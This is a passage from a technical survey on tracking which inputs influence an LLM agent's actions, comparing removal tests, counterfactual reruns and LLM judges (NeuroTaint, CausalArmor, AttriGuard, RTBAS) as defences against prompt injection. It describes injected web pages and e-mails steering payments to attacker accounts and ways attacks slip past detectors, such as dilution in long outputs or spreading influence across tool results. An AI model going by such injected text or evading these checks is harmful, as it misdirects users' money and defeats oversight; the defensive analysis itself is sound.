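They also tried a different architecture, the k-nearest-neighbours language model (kNN-LM), which keeps the documents out of the prompt. The program first runs the model over the documents and stores a vector for each position, together with the token that followed. When generating, it looks up the stored vectors closest to the current one and turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution, $p_{\text{kNN}}$. It then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

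$$p(y \mid x, C) = \gamma\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x, C) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

Removing a document changes only the lookup, because $p_{\text{LM}}$ doesn't depend on $C$. One extra pass through the model is therefore enough for any number of labels, but accuracy was much lower in the experiments below.

### Dilution in long outputs

Perplexity averages over the whole output, so one important token can disappear among many unimportant ones. Suppose an output has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and removing the untrusted page reduces one token of an account number to 0.01. The perplexity was

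$$0.9^{-1} \approx 1.11$$

and becomes

$$\left(0.9^{99} \cdot 0.01\right)^{-1/100} \approx 1.16.$$

The rise of 0.05 is well below the tolerance of 0.2, so the output passes as trusted. In the four-token call, a similar drop raised the perplexity by more than 2. If one of $n$ tokens becomes $r$ times less probable, the perplexity grows by a factor of $r^{1/n}$, which approaches 1 as the output gets longer. With the numbers used here, the label already passes at 28 tokens.

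An account number usually spans several tokens, and if the attacker invented it, most of them become improbable when the page is removed. If the probabilities of six tokens fall from 0.9 to 0.001, the output must be about 250 tokens long to pass the test. That is the length of an ordinary e-mail, but much longer than a typical payment call.

The single-token case is still realistic, because the model predicts each token partly from the output so far. In the earlier example, an e-mail claims that the landlord's old account is in use again, and the bank's record lists both accounts. Without the e-mail, the first token that distinguishes the old number from the current one is improbable. The remaining tokens stay probable, because the model can copy them from the record once that first token is in the output. The same thing happens when an agent explains its plan before it acts. The first mention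 of a false account number is improbable without the input that supplied it, but every later mention, including the one in the payment itself, is probable because the model can copy the number from its own earlier output.

A related problem is that perplexity can fail to reflect how well a model understands a long text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama-2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. The models' perplexity did not match their performance on most tasks that required understanding the text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) describes LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that gives some tokens more weight instead of treating them all equally.

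For an agent, the natural remedy is to compute the perplexity of only the consequential arguments, such as the recipient and the amount. λ-similarity allows this because its definition leaves the choice of utility open. The program would also have to drop any explanation that precedes the call, since the explanation may contain the false number. Without these changes, a system that released the original output under its new label could send money to an account that an attacker chose.

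### Results on three datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues built three datasets, since none existed for this problem, and tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2. For the synthetic records and the news articles, they scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, because the correct label applies to a particular answer and would be meaningless if the model answered wrongly.

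The earlier question about two people's social security numbers and birth dates comes from the *synthetic records*, a set of 128 documents with some duplication. Each of the 64 questions is paired with 14 documents, including all those needed to answer it, and every document has its own label. The search must find every minimal combination of documents that answers the question.

The *news articles* come from an existing fake-news dataset. Siddiqui and colleagues formed 240 pairs, each with a high-integrity and a low-integrity article on a similar topic, and had GPT-4 write 3,465 questions and answers. For 647 of these questions, the answer should get a better label than the union rule gives it.

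The *agent conversations* are 40 short, hand-written exchanges in which the model searches the web, e-mail or a calendar and may get back two documents of different integrity. In one, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A high-integrity source gives 8.4 million, and a low-integrity one gives about 8 million. The label can improve in half of the conversations, and in the other half the answer needs the low-integrity source.

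| Dataset | Model | Exact match | Improvable labels improved | Improvements that miss a needed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | 7B | 85.94% | | |
| | 70B | 85.94% | | |
| News, perfect retriever | 7B | 74.69% | 56.72% | 22.73% |
| | 70B | 73.45% | 39.26% | 18.59% |
| News, similarity search | 7B | 63.78% | 49.77% | 30.30% |
| | 70B | 64.50% | 39.88% | 26.08% |
| Agent conversations | 7B | | 85% | 5.56% |
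| | 70B | | 95% | 9.53% |

Finding the exact set of labels for 55 of 64 questions (86%) on the synthetic records is a strong result, given 16,384 possible labels per question. The kNN-LM variant was correct for only 53% with the smaller model and 58% with the larger. But the 86% depends partly on an additional pruning step. All the records have similar wording, so even an irrelevant one shows the model the answer's format, and removing it makes the answer slightly less probable. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore computed a Shapley value for each label, which is the average change in perplexity when documents with that label are present rather than absent, and discarded any combination containing a label with a low value. Without pruning, the exact match rate was about 81%. On the news articles, pruning made almost no difference.

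The news results are weaker. With a perfect retriever, which always supplies the articles needed for the answer, the 7B model improved 57% of the 647 improvable labels, or about 367. By the paper's definition, 23% of its improvements missed a label that the answer needed. The exact-match score suggests a worse problem. With two labels, an error is either a missed improvement or a label that is too permissive. An exact match of 74.69% implies about 877 errors, and only 280 of them can be missed improvements. The other 600 or so would have to be labels that were too permissive, outnumbering the correct improvements. The 23% figure and the exact-match score probably use different denominators. On the same questions, the union rule would be exactly right 81% of the time because most labels can't be improved.

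Replacing the perfect retriever with an ordinary similarity search lowered the exact match score by about ten points, because the search sometimes missed the necessary article. Siddiqui and colleagues also point to the quality of the questions that GPT-4 wrote.

In the agent conversations, the program scored the model's own answers, as it would have to in practice. With the smaller model, the label improved in 17 of the 20 cases where it could, and with the larger model in 19. One improvement was too permissive with the smaller model, and two with the larger. Asking the model which documents had mattered improved fewer labels. When Siddiqui and colleagues scored the reference answers instead, the test made no errors, and they trace almost all the mistakes to cases where the model couldn't answer the question even with every document available. Better models might therefore produce better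 labels. But with only 20 such cases, the true rate behind a score of 17 could plausibly be between about 62% and 97%. The conversations also involve harmless lookups and contain no attempt to manipulate the test.

### Choosing λ

The results depend heavily on λ. If it is too low, trivial changes in probability block an improvement to the label. If it is too high, the output passes even after the program has removed an input that the output needed. On the synthetic records, both models worked best at about the same value, though the larger one tolerated low values better. The news articles needed a noticeably higher λ, which Siddiqui and colleagues attribute to more difficult answers.

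This is partly because λ limits the absolute rise in perplexity. A tolerance of 0.2 allows an 18% rise from a perplexity of 1.11, but only a 4% rise from a perplexity of 5. A value that suits short, predictable tool calls may therefore be too strict for free prose, and an operator would need labeled examples from each application to set it. Siddiqui and colleagues tuned λ on the same datasets they used for evaluation, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

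No one appears to have published an independent replication or a rerun with newer models. Costa and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the removal test, describe the test as compatible with FIDES but leave it out for simplicity. *Ghost in the Agent* evaluates NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, but NeuroTaint detects reused content from shared wording and similar meaning, so its results provide little evidence about the removal test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with graded ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

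### Scoring sources one by one

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also use removal, but they estimate the importance of each individual source, usually a sentence, instead of testing a label. Their program draws random subsets of the $d$ sources and records the probability $f(v)$ of the original response for each subset. The vector $v$ has a 1 for every source that stays and a 0 for every source that goes. The program then fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response:

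$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of source $j$. A response usually depends on only a few sources, so the program uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero and therefore needs fewer subsets. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one summarisation dataset. Removing the sources it scored highest generally reduced the probability of the response at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or text similarity. When they inserted prompt injections into the context, the injected text received the highest score more than 95% of the time. The method can also score a selected part of the response, which would reduce dilution. However, it keeps the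 earlier part of the response unchanged, so a false account number in the agent's explanation could still hide the influence of the source that supplied it.

Random subsets handle duplicates better than leave-one-out ablation. If two e-mails contain the same false number, each one matters in the half of the subsets that lack the other, so both get a positive weight. But the weight halves with each further copy. With ten copies, a given e-mail matters in only one subset out of 512, so 32 random subsets would probably miss its influence. Copies don't affect the label test, because it removes all the untrusted documents together.

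*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out scoring, in part by using a smaller model in place of the one that wrote the response. It found that smaller models gave scores less faithful to the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues are more optimistic. Their two models scored equally on the synthetic records, and they infer from this that a small model could label the outputs of a large one.

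## Rerunning an agent's action without the suspect input

The likelihood test keeps the agent's output fixed and measures how probable it remains when part of the context is missing. In another counterfactual method, the tester removes or neutralises a region of the context, reruns the agent, and compares the new action with the original. If the agent proposes the same payment with and without the page about repairs, the page probably did not cause it.

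This method works with any hosted model because it needs only the model's output, not token probabilities. It also avoids dilution, since a call with a different account number counts as a different call however long the surrounding text is. But each test requires generating a new action, and chance affects the result because an agent can act differently on the same context.

### What to change and what to keep

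An agent may react to the deletion of a tool result, so NeuroTaint, the tracker from *Ghost in the Agent*, replaces the result with a neutral placeholder. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model restate everything the tools returned, keeping the facts but weakening the commands. The first level of rewriting turns structured data such as `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` into a plain sentence. The second level also turns instructions into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The third also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

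If the landlord's supposed new account number appears only on the web page, a placeholder removes it, so the agent can't pay that account again. Rewriting the page keeps the number, so the agent may well pay the account again, which makes the page look harmless. Placeholders are therefore better for propagating labels, though rewriting is better for detecting injected commands.

NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so it is vulnerable to the duplicate e-mail problem described earlier. AttriGuard avoids this problem by rewriting all the tool results together.

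The tester must also decide how much of the run to repeat. AttriGuard keeps the agent's past actions unchanged, changes only the tool results, and has the agent propose its next action. If the agent repeated the whole run, small differences in planning would add up until the two runs were no longer comparable. Repeating one step is also safe, because the agent proposes a call without running any tool. However, as in the likelihood test, a false account number in the agent's own earlier text can hide the page's influence. A labelling system would need to label that text and replace its untrusted parts too.

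Finally, the tester needs a rule for when two calls are the same. AttriGuard compares them in three steps:

1. If the rerun contains no call to the same tool, the original call fails.
2. If the rerun contains a call with the same tool and arguments, apart from formatting, the original call passes.
3. If only the arguments differ, a language model sees the user's task and both versions, and decides whether the original call still fits the task.

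In an experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, He and colleagues replaced the third step with a requirement for identical arguments. The test still stopped every attack, but the agent completed 64.7% of attack-free tasks, down from 70.6%. For a payment label, a fixed program could compare the recipient and amount exactly and ignore the reference line. Timing can also cause false mismatches, because the agent may propose two calls together in one run and separately in the other. AttriGuard reduces these mismatches by instructing the agent to issue all independent calls at once.

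### Sampling noise

Suppose an untrusted page claims that the rent is overdue. The agent pays in 10 of 10 runs with the page and in 3 of 10 without it. The estimated effect of the page is 0.7, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0 \cdot 0.0}{10} + \frac{0.3 \cdot 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.14.$$

This formula is too optimistic because it treats the first rate as certain when all ten runs agree. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval that handles such extreme results better, runs from 72% to 100% for 10 of 10 runs and from 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. The intervals don't overlap, so the page clearly has an effect.

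Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. When the agent pays about half the time, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$ for $n$ runs per arm. For an effect of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be 800, or 1,600 runs in total, which is more than a bank could do before each payment. Even with that many runs, a real effect of 0.05 would reach the threshold only about half the time.

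AttriGuard reruns each step once. In the example, a single rerun without the page would repeat the payment 30% of the time, and the page would appear to have had no influence. Requiring the same payment in each of three reruns would reduce that risk to 2.7%. But a harmless action that the agent repeats 95% of the time would fail this stricter test 14% of the time.

Lowering the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes most of the variation. It also hides some influence. If the page raises the probability of paying from 0.6 to 0.99, the agent pays with or without the page. The results are still not fully repeatable. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts. The calculations vary slightly with the load on the server, and a tiny difference can change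 which token is most probable.

### Sharing the random draws

To choose a token, a model's sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one per token, each as wide as its token's probability. It then draws a random number $u$ and picks the token whose slice contains it. The common random numbers technique uses the same $u$ at each position in both runs.

Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and pays with probability 0.55 with the page and 0.50 without it. If both runs use the same random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and pay whenever $u$ is below the relevant probability, they differ only when $u$ falls between 0.50 and 0.55, which happens in 5% of pairs. The variance of the difference falls from about 0.5 for independent runs to $0.05 - 0.05^2 = 0.0475$, so 76 pairs give the same precision as 800 independent runs per arm.

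With more than two tokens, the benefit is smaller. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with the page, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 without it. Only 0.1 of the probability has moved, from A to C, but this shifts both boundaries of B's slice. The runs now disagree for $u$ between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.7, which is 20% of the time. Mahale gives the general formula. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the upper boundaries of token $i$'s slice in the two runs, the probability of agreement is

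$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \min(P_i, Q_i) - \max(P_{i-1}, Q_{i-1})\bigr) \;\le\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the amount of probability moved, which is 0.1 here. Maximal coupling, a different way of sharing randomness, reaches the upper limit of 90%. It gives both runs the same token as often as their probabilities allow, and draws separate tokens only from the remaining probability.

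The gap grows with vocabulary size. With TV at 0.18, the two runs agreed 82% of the time under maximal coupling, whatever the vocabulary size. When they shared $u$ instead, agreement fell from 63% with 32 tokens to 0.4% with 100,000. Mahale obtained these figures from artificial distributions and did not test a language model. Maximal coupling also requires the full token distributions of both runs and control over the sampler, which users of hosted models usually don't have. Once the two runs choose different tokens, their contexts differ, so later choices are less likely to match.

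### Rerunning the rest of the trajectory

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns everything after the intervention. The program records each state, action and tool result, and a separate function scores the final outcome. The program can make the agent choose a step again, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model. The agent then continues freely from that point, $K$ times, and the program reports the change in the outcome with confidence intervals. Of these interventions, replacing a tool result is the closest to a test for labels. It could show that a page influenced an early search, which then led to a payment several steps later.

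Rerunning all the later steps also redraws their random choices. Mahale demonstrates the problem with an artificial four-step process whose outcome in the recorded run was 1. The first step had no connection to the outcome, but rerunning from there also redrew, at even odds, the result of the second step, a retrieval that decided the outcome. The average outcome fell to 0.5, so the irrelevant first step appeared to have an effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval. With shared random draws, the first step's effect was 0 and the retrieval's was still −0.5. A tester who wants a label can also avoid this error by averaging several runs of the original context instead of relying on one recorded run, because replacing an irrelevant region then leaves the average unchanged.

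Shah instead blames the latest step whose effect is clearly not zero. After that step, choosing again no longer changes the outcome. In 60 runs of Mahale's process, this rule always selected the final tool call, whereas the retrieval had the largest effect under shared draws in 52 of them. Both results can help someone debug an agent, but a label has to reflect the retrieval because untrusted data would have entered there.

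When two steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility among the steps. In a test process with three steps, the agent chose all the steps again and a recorded failure recurred in 9% of runs, which left an effect of 0.91 to divide. The two responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about zero. This confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known, but the process was artificial.

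The main obstacle to rerunning a whole trajectory is that real tools could repeat their side effects, such as sending the rent a second time. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces faulty steps to repair failed runs. It re-executed the later steps on only one of its four benchmarks, a Python coding task. On the others, which included web searches, it predicted the outcome.

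### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which combines a causal test with text matching. It builds a provenance graph from the log of a finished run, with a node for each tool call and edges that record how labelled data moved between calls. When an agent saves text to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with the text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast and puts it in a report three days later. A tracker that discards its labels at the end of each session would miss that the report contains confidential data.

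For every call to a sink, the graph supplies the sources that could have reached it. NeuroTaint then looks for reused content in four ways, starting with the cheapest:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source when the tool returned it.
2. It measures shared wording by the longest common subsequence of the two texts, divided by the length of the shorter one. A ratio of 0.15 is enough.
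3. It compares meaning with embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. The required similarity is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It repeats that comparison with short chunks of the source, so that one injected sentence can stand out from a long page.

NeuroTaint tests for control influence only if all four checks fail. It gives a language model the original history and a copy with the source replaced by a placeholder, and asks whether the agent would still make the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint records an influence. According to the published prompt, the result is the model's prediction about a rerun, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

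The same paper introduces TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the source is supposed to influence the sink. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini and ran each scenario five times. A scenario counted as detected if a detector raised an alarm in at least three of the five runs.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES errors |
|---|---|---|---|
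| Content reused in the same or similar words | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Content paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Content carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Source steers the call without leaving content in it | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Other scenarios with influence | 28 | 1 | 18 |
| Ordinary scenarios without influence | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and output only share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
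| Model already knows the content | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Overall, 92.1% of NeuroTaint's alarms were correct (its precision), and it detected 93.5% of the influences (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence. NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark, and they scored FIDES as a detector of actual influence, although Costa and colleagues designed it to enforce a policy even when the true influence is unknown. A program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have an F1 score of 0.667, well above that of FIDES. In four of the frameworks, FIDES raised no alarms, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Union propagation can't miss a correctly labelled source in the same session, so the missing alarms may result from how the developers connected FIDES to those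 frameworks. On two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same.

NeuroTaint's own figures also need caution. The paper mentions a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", compared with the usual 0.60. If NeuroTaint used the higher threshold in the scenarios without influence, it was less likely to raise false alarms there, which would inflate its precision. It also raised an alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and output only shared a topic. These scenarios resemble the harmless e-mail that repeats the landlord's correct account number, so NeuroTaint could over-taint the payment there.

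The audit adds about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each causal test uses 457 tokens on average. But the audit happens after the run, so it can't stop a payment. It could help investigators trace one, or correct the labels on saved notes before the agent reads them again.

### Testing a tool call before it runs

*CausalArmor* describes a defence that acts before the call runs, but only for privileged tools such as those that send messages or change data. It measures the influence of an input $X$ on a proposed call $Y$ by leaving $X$ out of the context:

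$$\bar{\Delta}_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}.$$

The program calculates this for the user's request $U$ and for each untrusted tool result $S$. It flags a result when

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is normally zero. This part is a likelihood test, which a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, carries out in one batch. The agent chooses again only after an alarm. By then another model has removed suspected instructions from the flagged results, and the program has blanked out the agent's reasoning from that point on. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, since the agent could pick up the injected plan again from its own notes.

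CausalArmor performed well in DoomArena, a test in which an attacking model reads the conversation and plants instructions in a shop's product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of attack-free tasks with CausalArmor, compared with 73.6% without it, and took 38% longer. PIGuard, a trained classifier, reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%, but the agent completed only 55.1% of tasks.

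CausalArmor can have a low attack success rate and still assign incorrect labels. In the four-token rent payment from the previous section, the page supplies a false account number. Removing the page reduces the probability of that number from 0.8 to 0.01, so the page's influence is $\ln(80)/4 \approx 1.1$. If removing the user's request reduces the probability of the tool name from 0.9 to 0.001, the request's influence is $\ln(900)/4 \approx 1.7$, and CausalArmor does not flag the page because the request had more influence. The payment should still be labeled untrusted, since the attacker chose where the money goes. An attacker could also spread the influence over several tool results so that none of them exceeds the threshold. *CausalArmor* acknowledges this possibility but describes such attacks as difficult to write.

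AttriGuard reruns the agent itself. He et al. tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with four models and four fixed styles of injection. No attacks succeeded at the default setting, the second level of rewriting. At the first level, with GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks in one style succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 67% of attack-free tasks with the defence and 58% without it. With Llama 3.3 70B, it completed 54% with the defence and 60% without it. There were only 92 tasks, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

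The rerun roughly doubled Llama's token use and made both models almost three times slower. Llama also completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 calls. He and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to harmless differences between the original run and the rerun. If each harmless call had a 2% chance of failing the comparison, 30% of 18-call tasks would include at least one wrongly blocked call.

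They also gave an attacking program a description of the defence, feedback on its decisions and 200 attempts per case. The attack succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Because the sample is small, the true rate for Gemini could plausibly be between about 3% and 16%. Still, the same procedure defeated MELON in 82% of cases with Gemini. MELON uses the opposite test, rerunning the agent without the user's request and flagging a possible injection if the same call appears anyway.

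AttriGuard is even further from label propagation than CausalArmor, because it deliberately allows untrusted text to supply facts and arguments. In an example from He et al., a user tells an agent to e-mail Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. AttriGuard should let either message through, since the user made the recipient depend on the page. The call's integrity label should still be untrusted, because whoever controls the page chooses the recipient. He et al. also exclude cases where the user leaves the whole decision to untrusted text, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". Blocking those calls could defeat the user's purpose, but a label would still have to record where the instructions came from, so that a policy could refuse a payment that someone else had added to the list.

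## Asking a language model which inputs mattered

NeuroTaint relies on a language model to predict what a rerun would do. A designer can go further and ask a model directly which inputs mattered. One question can cover every region in the context, the method doesn't need token probabilities, and the model can generate reasons that a person can check.

There are three ways to ask a language model which inputs mattered. In introspection, the agent's own model answers a question about an output it has just produced. An after-the-fact judge is a separate model that reads the finished output together with its context. A screener is a separate model that runs before any output exists and predicts which regions the next step will need. In the rent example, introspection and the after-the-fact judge both explain a payment the agent has already proposed. A screener receives only the request, the bank's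 record and the page about repairs, and has to predict that the payment will need the record but not the page.

### Models reporting on their own answers

Siddiqui and colleagues used introspection as the baseline for their removal test. On the synthetic records, a correct reply had to list every minimal combination of the 14 documents that answers the question. The model saw one worked example and answered the other 63 questions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 got one completely right (1.59%), and the 70-billion-parameter version got eight (12.70%). The removal test scored 86% with either model.

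This scoring is strict, since one missing combination makes the whole answer count as wrong, but giving partial credit barely improves the results. On average, only about 15% of the combinations that the larger model listed were correct. The task is difficult partly because it requires searching for combinations as well as judging influence.

Introspection did much better on the agent conversations, which have only two labels and at most two retrieved documents. The smaller model improved the label in 9 of the 20 cases where an improvement was possible (45%), and none of its improvements was too permissive. The larger model improved 16 of 20 (80%), but 11% of its improvements (2 of 18) missed a label that the answer needed. The removal test improved 17 of the 20 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

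The larger model was clearly better at introspection on both datasets, but model size made little difference in the removal test. Siddiqui and colleagues treat their introspection results as a lower bound because the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Current models would probably also do better than Llama-2.

### The RTBAS judge

Zhong and colleagues use a language model as a screener in RTBAS. Before the agent writes each new message, the program takes these steps:

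1. It puts a pair of numbered markers around every region of the context.
2. It gives the judge its instructions twice, once in the system message and again after the end of the context.
3. It forces the judge to reply by calling a particular function, so the reply arrives as a well-formed list of regions and not as free text.
4. It looks up the labels of the listed regions and joins them.

The program then hides every region that the joined label does not admit, before the agent writes its message. If region 1 is the request, region 2 is the bank's record and region 3 is the page about repairs, the judge should list regions 1 and 2. The payment then gets the label (trusted, private).

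A mistake in the judge's list matters only if it changes the join. If the judge lists the record but omits the request, the label is still (trusted, private), which admits the request. If it omits the record, the label becomes (trusted, public), and the agent has to work without the landlord's account number.

Zhong and colleagues emphasise that their judge needs one call per message, while they estimate that the removal search would need 16 to 64 extra calls for a lattice with four to six levels. Those figures are $2^4$ and $2^6$, which seem too pessimistic for levels in a single order, where the search takes at most three to five passes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the judge still raised the average price per task from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds. In preliminary tests, small local models performed poorly as general-purpose screeners.

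### The privacy benchmark

To measure how well their screeners track private data, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks by hand: 12 for a payment app, 12 for flight booking and 13 for online shopping. Each task starts in the middle of a conversation that may already contain marked private data, such as a passport number, a card number or a list of past orders. The user then makes a request, and the agent may need several tool calls to fulfil it. The researchers identified by hand which calls revealed private data and therefore required the user's confirmation.

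They compared the judge with a second screener, which estimates dependence from a small model's attention scores, and with two simple rules. One rule hides all private data and never asks the user, and the other asks the user before every call.

| Method | False positives (needless prompts) | False negatives (missing prompts) | Exact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0% | 51.4% | 22.3% |
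| Always ask | 29.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Judge | 8.1% | 10.8% | 70.0% |
| Attention screener | 16.2% | 10.8% | 57.3% |

The column headings for the two error rates use the terms in their usual sense. Zhong and colleagues swap the two definitions in their text, but that can't be right. A system that always asks can't miss a leak, so its 0% must be the rate of missing prompts and its 29.7% the rate of needless ones. Their table of exact matches also mislabels a column, putting the judge's name above two. The accompanying text gives more than 70% for the judge and 57% for the attention screener.

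The error rates also have an unusual denominator. A false positive rate is normally the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, so a system that always asks would have a rate of 100%. All the error rates in the table correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 37, so they appear to be shares of all tasks. Always asking produced a needless prompt in 11 tasks, which is probably close to the number where one was possible. The judge produced one in 3 tasks and the attention screener in 6, or 27% and 55% of those 11. Both screeners therefore look less accurate than the published rates suggest. With so few tasks, the difference between them could also be due to chance.

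In this benchmark, a false negative means that the system hid private data the task needed and carried on without asking, not that it leaked data. For example, an agent might try to book a flight without the card number. The rule that hides everything produced false negatives in 19 tasks, and each screener did so in 4.

The exact-label test is stricter. Each label listed the categories of private data that a call would reveal, so that a user could agree to share a card number but not a social security number. The judge gave the right set of categories in 70% of calls. The attention screener did so in 57.3%, barely better than the 56.7% for the rule that assumes every call reveals everything. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the judge does better because it can reason explicitly about dependencies, which may help with unfamiliar tasks and subtle connections.

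The difference had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. If the user refused every prompt, the agent completed 40% of the tasks with the judge and 43% with the attention screener. Of 15 tasks that a human expert could complete without a prompt, the screeners lost one, because they treated the user's past bookings as relevant to a new flight search. The benchmark covers accidental leaks only, so it doesn't measure how the judge performs against an attacker.

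### Different questions about the same action

The question "Which inputs influenced this call?" can have several correct answers. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The agent chose the cancellation tool because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it took the reservation number from the customer's original request. Similarly, the user's request explains why an agent calls send_money, even if a stranger's web page supplied the account number. A judge that names only the request gives a reasonable answer, but the payment would then be labeled trusted.

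Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, A3Bench, in which every item includes a specific question. It contains 1,396 questions about actions in recorded runs, which come from AgentDojo and from $\tau^2$-bench, a simulation of customer service. The questions cover four relations:

- *policy basis*: which rule governed the action
- *parameter provenance*: where the value of an argument came from
- *failure propagation*: how an earlier failure led to the action
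- *unsafe behaviour*: which earlier text led to an unsafe action

Each question has one correct source and usually a chain of later steps that carry the information forward. GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations, and people checked them. Half of the runs have about 23 or more steps before the action, and the source is typically five steps back.

For the main test, Liu and colleagues gave several models the complete record, the action and the question, and asked each for a single source. These models therefore worked as after-the-fact judges. On 1,041 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the annotated source in 60.4% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 57.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.5%. The researchers' own system, which combines rankings that three small models produce from gradients, reached 64.5%. Accuracy varied much more between questions than between methods:

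| Question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gradient system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 54.3% | 85.9% |
| Parameter provenance | 67.7% | 36.5% |
| Failure propagation | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 98.8% | 94.8% |

The results on unsafe behaviour are encouraging because a good judge could nearly always find the text behind an unsafe action. But a labelling system doesn't know in advance which actions are unsafe, so it can't rely on asking a judge what caused them. Parameter provenance matters more for a payment, and Sonnet was wrong about the provenance of one argument in three.

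Some of these errors would leave the label unchanged. In one run, an agent looked up a postcode in a customer's order history, used it to update one order, and used it again to update the customer's account. The gradient system attributed the postcode in the account update to the first update instead of the lookup. In 73% of its errors on parameter provenance, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the original. If the program has propagated labels correctly from step to step, the later mention carries the same label as the original. On policy questions, Sonnet typically erred by choosing a general description of the agent's duties instead of the specific rule. Both are in the system message, so they would also have the same label.

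In other cases, the correct answer is debatable. In one failure-propagation example, a customer gives a wrong e-mail address, the agent looks it up, the tool returns an error, and the customer supplies another address. The benchmark lists the first lookup as the source of the second, but the customer's mistake or the error message would be equally defensible answers, and these might have different labels. Of the benchmark's questions, 17.6% were flagged by at least one human reviewer, always because another source was plausible. Without the flagged questions, Sonnet's accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gradient system's to 70.4%.

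Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of making the question vaguer. For the same run and action, they changed only the question and checked how highly the gradient method ranked the original source. The score is 1 if the source comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. The average was 0.671 with the original question and 0.510 with a question about only the source of the action. In a separate set of runs, all the questions concerned arguments of the call, and the score was 0.515 for questions that named the argument and 0.228 for questions about the arguments in general.

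These experiments tested a gradient-based method, so the drop might be smaller for a judge that reasons in words. Still, a labelling system should ask separately about the choice of tool and each consequential argument, request all the sources for each rather than just one, and then join the labels of those sources. For example, a payment that takes its account number from the bank's record and its amount from an e-mail needs both labels.

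### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Research on debugging agents provides more evidence about after-the-fact judges. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs. Three human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. GPT-4o, as the judge, then had to find both. It read each log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake.

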